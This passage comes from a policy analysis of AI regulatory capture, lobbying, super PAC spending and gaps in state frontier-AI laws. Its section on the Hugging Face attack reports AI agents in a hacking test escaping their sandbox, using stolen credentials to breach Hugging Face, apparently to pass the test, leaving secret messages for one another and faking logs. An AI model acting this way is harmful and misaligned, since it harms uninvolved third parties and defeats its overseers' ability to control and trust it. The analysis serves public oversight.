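Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen said that companies influence policy by shaping which issues get attention, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 influence over academics.

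These are the opinions of a small group, collected before any of the current state laws existed and before AI companies began spending heavily on elections. But they fit fairly well with what happened to the state bills. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both became weaker during negotiation, and neither ended up with requirements that only large companies could meet.

Later work has looked at influence over evidence. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article, called for policy to rest on better evidence. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the article did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies. The five included Meta's vice president for AI research and the founders of several AI businesses. The article's advice may still be sound, but such ties complicate any plan to have independent experts draft the rules,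 because many of the best qualified academics also have a stake in a company.

Established interests outside the AI industry may want to shape the law too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools, health care, finance, lawyers and media companies among the groups whose interests AI could threaten. A regulator that listened to them might protect old professions from AI without making AI safer.

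None of this work measures how much a company's money or access changed a law. Comparing drafts of a bill comes closer to doing so. For example, the list of changes to SB 53 in September 2025 shows what legislators gave up while trying to satisfy the bill's opponents, but not which changes they would have made anyway.

### Lobbying and election spending

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million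 in the first half of the year, while Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million. The older companies also lobby on many subjects besides AI, and these totals don't show what any company asked for.

Election spending was much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the midterms. The contest was mainly between two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

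Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of the money went to elections.

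The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and Sledge found that about two-fifths of it went to one Manhattan congressional race, in which Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, was running. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports more than $8.1 million in spending against Bores and about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without sending an opponent of regulation to Congress.

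Both networks had become more cautious by the general election. Only 5 percent of the spending that Sledge tracked went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on such a race was $4.8 million for a Republican in South Carolina's Senate contest, who lost. Most Republicans either network backed in close races also lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

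Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political spending, writes that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. The 2026 results are poor evidence for that, since Leading the Future still did not have its national rulebook by early December. But election results can't show whether the money scared some legislators out of introducing bills. The attack on Bores was expensive enough for any other state legislator who hoped to enter Congress to notice.

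The Bores race alone shows that some political money supports AI regulation. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety nonprofit and whom the Project On Government Oversight quotes as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But the race also shows that the best-funded campaign for AI safety depends partly on an established developer, which could stop funding it.

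### Sincere or strategic?

Leading developers' positions on AI safety bills are good evidence against a united industry plan to shut out competitors. Developers with such a plan would likely agree with each other and welcome strict bills. But OpenAI and others opposed SB 1047, the strictest bill, and OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on SB 3444 and on the Massachusetts evaluations, which Anthropic supported. These positions are weaker evidence about any one company's motives, because each has both an honest explanation and a self-interested one.

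| Position | Sincere explanation | Strategic explanation | What would help tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI opposed SB 1047** | It thought the bill would do more harm than good | It wanted to avoid the duties and penalties | Whether it backs a better-designed bill that would cost it as much |
| **Anthropic opposed SB 3444** | It thought careless developers should pay for disasters | It could embarrass a rival and lose little, since the bill was unlikely to pass | Whether it opposes a similar shield that has a good chance of passing |
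| **OpenAI moved from SB 3444 to SB 315** | It changed its mind about audits | It wanted to escape criticism and head off stricter bills | Whether it asks for audits where nobody is pressing for them |
| **Anthropic backed evaluations every four months** | It thinks frontier models are dangerous enough to need them | It could comply more easily than its rivals | Whether it backs duties that would cost it more than its rivals |

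Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers wanted the same law for different reasons, and one company can have both kinds of reason. Many of Anthropic's staff may believe that models need frequent outside evaluation, while others may notice that the requirement would burden Google more than Anthropic.

Private documents are better evidence of a company's motives than public statements, because the company has less reason to manage its image in them. Anthropic's draft bill would let evaluators certify themselves. A company that cared only about safety would presumably want the government to license evaluators, but so would a company trying to burden smaller competitors, because licensed evaluators would probably be scarcer and more expensive. The draft fits neither motive very well. It looks more like the work of a company that wants national rules soon but doesn't want the government to control them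 too much.

A change in a company's market position also gives evidence about its motives. Anthropic's valuation passed OpenAI's in May 2026. If Anthropic had supported safety laws mainly to slow down a stronger rival, it should have lost interest after that, but it backed the stricter Massachusetts bill that summer. However, a leading company also gains from rules that are hard for others to follow. The strategic explanation can fit almost anything after the fact, so it is useful only if its supporters predict what a company will do next. For example, they could predict that Anthropic will stop asking for frequent evaluations once an evaluation delays a major release.

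## Which AI risks does no negotiator represent, and who could speak for them?

A developer may sincerely want safer AI and still do little for people who are not its customers, so those people need someone else to negotiate for them. Catastrophic risk does have advocates, though critics of stakeholder bargains sometimes assume it has none. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than 50 supporters. The supporters included Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, the Dutch Existential Risk Observatory, and Israel's Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience. The resulting law names mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

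But a risk can have an advocate and still get little protection. Five risks differ a good deal in both respects:

| Risk | Who bears it | Who spoke for them | What enacted law does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control over AI** | Potentially everyone | Safety groups, some scientists, Anthropic | All three state laws and the EU code name it; developers decide how to address it |
| **Models used or tested inside a company** | Outside companies and the public | Safety groups; later, state attorneys general | California and New York get confidential summaries; EU coverage is disputed |
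| **Serious harm below the legal thresholds** | Smaller groups of victims | Consumer and children's groups, mostly on other bills | Mainly general law |
| **Harm in other countries** | People with no vote in the United States | A few foreign safety groups | California counts foreign victims but has no procedure for warning their governments |
| **Harm to future people** | People not yet born | Some safety groups | Covered only if it comes from a single incident |

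### Small, distant and future victims

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If a model carried out a thousand separate cyberattacks that each did $10 million of damage, the total would be $10 billion, but no single attack would count as a catastrophe. A developer could leave all of them out of its safety framework.

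Ordinary law can often deal with smaller harms, because the victims can sue and the company can afford to pay, and this is the usual defense of high thresholds. But a victim first has to find out whose model caused the damage.

The definition does not limit where victims live, so a disaster in Kenya would count as much as one in California. But it excludes lawful activity of the federal government, an exclusion that probably matters most to people abroad. The act lets the state share incident reports with its own officials and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's law is narrower, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes its geographic scope as limited to New York.

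Advocates for the living often protect future people incidentally, because anyone who wants to survive a sudden AI disaster also wants to prevent one that would end humanity. The 1987 appliance standards helped later generations in the same way. But the two groups' interests can conflict. Someone who is seriously ill today might accept a higher risk of catastrophe in exchange for faster medical research, while people born a century from now would gain little from the speed and could lose everything. The law also puts human extinction in the same category as an accident that kills 51 people, and it does not cover harm that builds up over decades.

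### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that fetched software from outside. They moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, apparently to find out how to pass the test.

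About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and it detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI had connected the incident to its own models. Hugging Face does not appear among the organizations that took a position on SB 53. Like telephone users during the wiretap talks, it had a stake in someone else's security but little reason to think about it at the time.

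Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Since nobody was hurt, whether they did depends on the category for models that deceive their developers. KQED reported that California's law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but this test was designed to measure hacking, not to bring out deception.

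When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had hidden anything. Mission Local reports that the evaluation group METR later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That makes deception much easier to show. But the law also requires the deception to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a company can easily argue that breaking into one website does not.

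Arnold and Llerena's strongest objection is that the reporting threshold is circular. Officials need the details of an incident to judge how dangerous it was, but they are entitled to a report only if it was dangerous enough. Even a mandatory report has to include little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies.

The public has mostly had to rely on what companies choose to disclose. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

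### Models that never leave the company

Kwon and Casper explain why models can be more dangerous inside a company than outside it. Internally, developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They may also let a model change the company's code or start training runs, which no customer could let it do. Customers and outside researchers cannot report problems with a model they have never seen.

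California's and New York's laws cover companies' internal use of their AI models. A developer's framework must address models that the developer uses "extensively" inside the company, although neither law defines that word. Large developers must also give the state a summary, normally every three months, of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made these assessments public, but legislators made them confidential in September 2025 to satisfy opponents.

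Trade associations still objected that hackers or foreign governments might steal the summaries from the state. This concern is reasonable, but it is a better argument for protecting the summaries than for not collecting them. Kwon and Casper mainly complain that neither state can independently check what developers report. The Illinois audits will partly address this from 2028.

European law is less clear. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers models that only their developer uses. Kwon and Casper think it often does, because the Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use and exempts only those built solely for scientific research. The Commission's possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may help settle the question.

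### No duty to be adequate

Loss of control has the best advocates of the five risks, so it is a good test of how much advocates can achieve. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to "adequately address the risks" of frontier AI.

This is true of the three state laws. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations", but the committee's staff noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that California has no systematic way to check whether developers follow their own frameworks, so it must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions.

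ARI's claim is too broad for Europe, where the AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks and the Commission can challenge how they do it. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed evaluators would also have reported on whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate, though a duty to commission a report is weaker than a duty to fix the problems it finds.

The gap matters more if developers lower their own standards, because a law that only holds companies to their own promises protects the public less each time those promises get weaker. ARI says that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute similarly found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points. ARI and the institute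 both campaign for regulation, so they have a reason to emphasize such changes.

The safety groups took part in the negotiations and did not overlook adequacy, but they had no good alternative to the deal on offer. Governor Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and Senator Wiener told KQED that he worked with the governor on another bill "that he would sign".

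ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards covering five risks, including loss of control and the automation of AI research. The standards would apply to internal use as well as public release. Private firms could eventually help check whether developers follow their frameworks, but only the government could decide whether a framework was good enough. In an emergency, the government could halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

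ARI would let the regulator relax a technical rule only if the public's margin of safety did not shrink, and the weakness is again that there is no accepted test for this. A regulator could still do some good without one, for example by noticing that a framework does not explain how the company would contain a model during a hacking exercise.

### What senators heard

Advocates may also start at a disadvantage because of what legislators already believe. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six AI hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the 21 witnesses by affiliation and grouped statements from about 15 hours of testimony into recurring themes.

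Three assumptions came up repeatedly among both industry witnesses and senators:

- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Its development is inevitable.
- American companies must build it to protect the country's values and its lead over China.

Senators often repeated witnesses' claims without their caveats. Sam Altman said OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer but could not yet do so. In a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

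Leach's list of 21 witnesses is more mixed than the paper's claim that they "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry. The paper labels eight simply as technology industry and lists five more as having past or partial ties to it. Those five include Yoshua Bengio, who has warned about loss of control, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who testified at a hearing on insiders' perspectives. The remaining eight included academics, media executives and one state official. Nobody on the list came from a union or a consumer group.

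The paper illustrates its themes with quotations but does not count how often each came up, so it cannot show how widely senators held these views. It also does not establish that the assumptions affected any law. Blumenthal told one hearing that he did not expect a pause in AI development, yet he later sponsored a bill for federal testing of advanced models. Believing that AI is inevitable did not stop him from wanting to regulate it, though it may have led him to rule out a pause too early.

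The third assumption is a particular problem for people abroad. In the passages Leach quotes, other countries appear mostly as rivals or as examples of how not to regulate. A senator who sees China as a competitor may not ask what an American model could do to people there.

### Can safety groups be trusted to stand in?

Nobody elected the safety organizations, and much of their money comes from a few rich donors with ties to the industry. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and funds many other safety groups, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Brad Carson, who runs ARI, co-founded Public First, the political network that Anthropic backs. A group with such ties might go easy on one developer, or favor rules that its donor's company could follow more easily than its rivals could.

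Their record so far suggests that they are fairly independent. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which would have applied to Anthropic too. Encode attacked Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026, and ARI wants anyone who checks a developer's safety work to need government approval, which that draft did not require.

The charge that these groups are unaccountable is harder to answer. If a safety group bargains badly for people in Kenya, they cannot vote it out or quit it as members could. They may not even know that it claimed to act for them. They have no such power over the trade associations in the negotiation either, but those associations mostly speak for their own members, who can leave. The best available check is probably rivalry among advocates, because other groups will criticize one that makes a poor deal.

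### Officials, whistleblowers and insurers

Voters can remove state officials, some of whom have already acted for third parties. After the attack on Hugging Face, 15 states jointly demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and deceiving the public about its safety practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the problem is that common, OpenAI's reply also supports a rule that applies to all of them.

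Bonta is relying on general laws, which can reach harms that legislators did not foresee when they wrote SB 53. The fines are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so it would take 400 of them to equal the $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53. He also wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits, which could affect the company much more. But an attorney general who must win elections in California has little reason to spend the state's money on victims in other countries.

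Whistleblowers know more than any official, but SB 53's own protections cover only employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a danger while working on something else would have to rely on general employment law. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in New York's final act. Whistleblowers can also only supply information, which someone else has to use in a negotiation.

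Outside investigators can sometimes get similar information with the company's consent. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could redact their report, but METR (2026) says OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. A more secretive company could have refused them access.

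Insurers would have a financial reason to prevent disasters, since they would pay for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists ways insurers have reduced harm elsewhere, such as inspecting their customers, charging riskier ones more and refusing to cover the worst. But insurance can also make a company more careless, because somebody else pays for its accidents, and insurers may underprice risk to win business.

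Trout thinks insurance could still make frontier AI safer on balance if the law required developers to buy it. Without that requirement, a company that could never pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one, because bankruptcy already limits what it can lose. Trout would prefer a single specialized insurer that covers only catastrophic risks, ideally owned by the developers it insures. Those owners would watch one another closely, since each would help pay for the others' disasters. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research.

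Even a well-designed insurer cares only about claims it might have to pay. It would give little weight to foreign victims who cannot sue in an American court, or to damage above the policy's limit. It would have no financial reason to guard against human extinction, because nobody would be left to file a claim.

### Giving absent people more power

The law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a more ambitious remedy in 1992. They worried that the close cooperation that makes regulation work well also makes it easy for a company to capture its regulator. They would give a public-interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with companies, and the same power to take violators to court. If the regulator was too lenient with a company, the group could act instead.

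This works only if other groups can compete for the role, because companies could otherwise capture the group as well. The group must also be willing to leave cooperative companies alone, since a company that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to cooperate.

Frontier AI has enough rival advocacy groups to meet the first condition. But California lets only officials with a specific need to know see developers' reports on internal use, so legislators would have to change the law to give the group access and find a way to vet its staff. The arrangement also requires a capable regulator, which no American state yet has for frontier AI. Its main attraction is that the group could sue. The Natural Resources Defense Council had that right in the 1980s, which was a large part of why appliance makers negotiated with the organization.

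Governments can also pay for advocates. California's utilities commission reimburses groups that make a substantial contribution to its decisions, and utility customers cover the cost. A levy on developers could finance a similar program for AI. ARI proposes to pass evaluators' fees through a fund run by the regulator, so that evaluators do not depend on the companies they examine. The same fund could pay advocates.

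Some countries have given future people an official representative. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The commissioner can review public bodies' work and make recommendations but cannot block a decision. Hungary created a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2008 and reduced the post to a deputy's role in 2012. An office like this needs living supporters to survive, because future people cannot object when it is weakened.

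Publishing drafts early takes far fewer resources. The last major amendments to SB 53 were dated September 5, 2025, six days before the September 11 committee hearing, and committee staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. By contrast, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had time to respond to criticism of their June draft. Early publication helps only people who have someone to read the draft for them, but it would at least let foreign governments and small advocacy groups object in time.

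A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people study a question and make recommendations, needs no organized group. In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute used two citizens' juries to ask when people want an explanation of an AI system's decision. Jurors generally preferred accuracy to explanations in medical cases, but wanted explanations in hiring and criminal justice. The regulator drew on these findings in its guidance to companies.

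In November 2023 eleven people took part in a People's Panel on AI alongside the British government's AI safety summit. One of their seven recommendations was a global body for AI that would include citizens and poorer countries. The government had not promised to adopt any of the recommendations.

Assemblies seem best suited to questions of value, such as how much risk a developer may impose on people who never agreed to it. That question is central to the adequacy gap, and engineers have no special authority to answer it. An assembly of Americans would not include foreigners or future generations, but its members might consider them fairly because they wouldn't be protecting a product or trying to please donors. Legislators could give the assembly's answer some force by requiring the regulator to adopt its limit on risk or publish reasons for choosing another.
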